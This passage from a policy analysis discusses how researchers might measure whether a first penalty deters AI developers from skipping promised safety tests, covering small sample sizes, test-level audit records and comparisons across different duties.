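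The effect of a first penalty also depends on which duty it enforces. A penalty for a late incident report would probably make developers report incidents faster, because reporting costs little. But it would give them much less evidence about whether the state could detect a skipped test, so they might leave their testing unchanged. A first penalty for a false safety claim would be more useful, because the state would have to compare the developer's claim with its test records and show that it could find the difference.

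Researchers would struggle to measure this effect among AI developers because they would have far fewer observations. Shimshack and Ward had nearly 33,000 monthly observations of mills. Suppose six developers release 30 models a year in total and skip a promised test on six of them. If a penalty cut that to two the following year, the same two-thirds fall as among the mills, a change at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if the penalty had no effect. Three years of data from before the penalty and three from after would give a much clearer answer, but the effect on the mills weakened in the second year, and the models and laws would have changed by then.

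Auditors could provide more data by recording each promised test instead of each release. If every developer promised 40 tests per model, 30 releases a year would yield 1,200 tests. For each test, the auditor could note whether the developer ran it before release, ran it late, dropped it from the framework or skipped it. Results from the same company would tend to be correlated, so researchers would learn less from these tests than from 1,200 independent cases, but still far more than from 30 releases.

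Comparing how rivals carry out different duties would help to rule out other explanations. If a court penalised a developer for skipping a test, and rivals then ran more of their promised tests but filed incident reports no sooner, the penalty would be the likely cause. If both improved at once, the cause might be a new law or a recent accident. Researchers would need records from before the penalty, so the Illinois audits, which don't begin until 2028, couldn't show what a penalty in 2027 changed.
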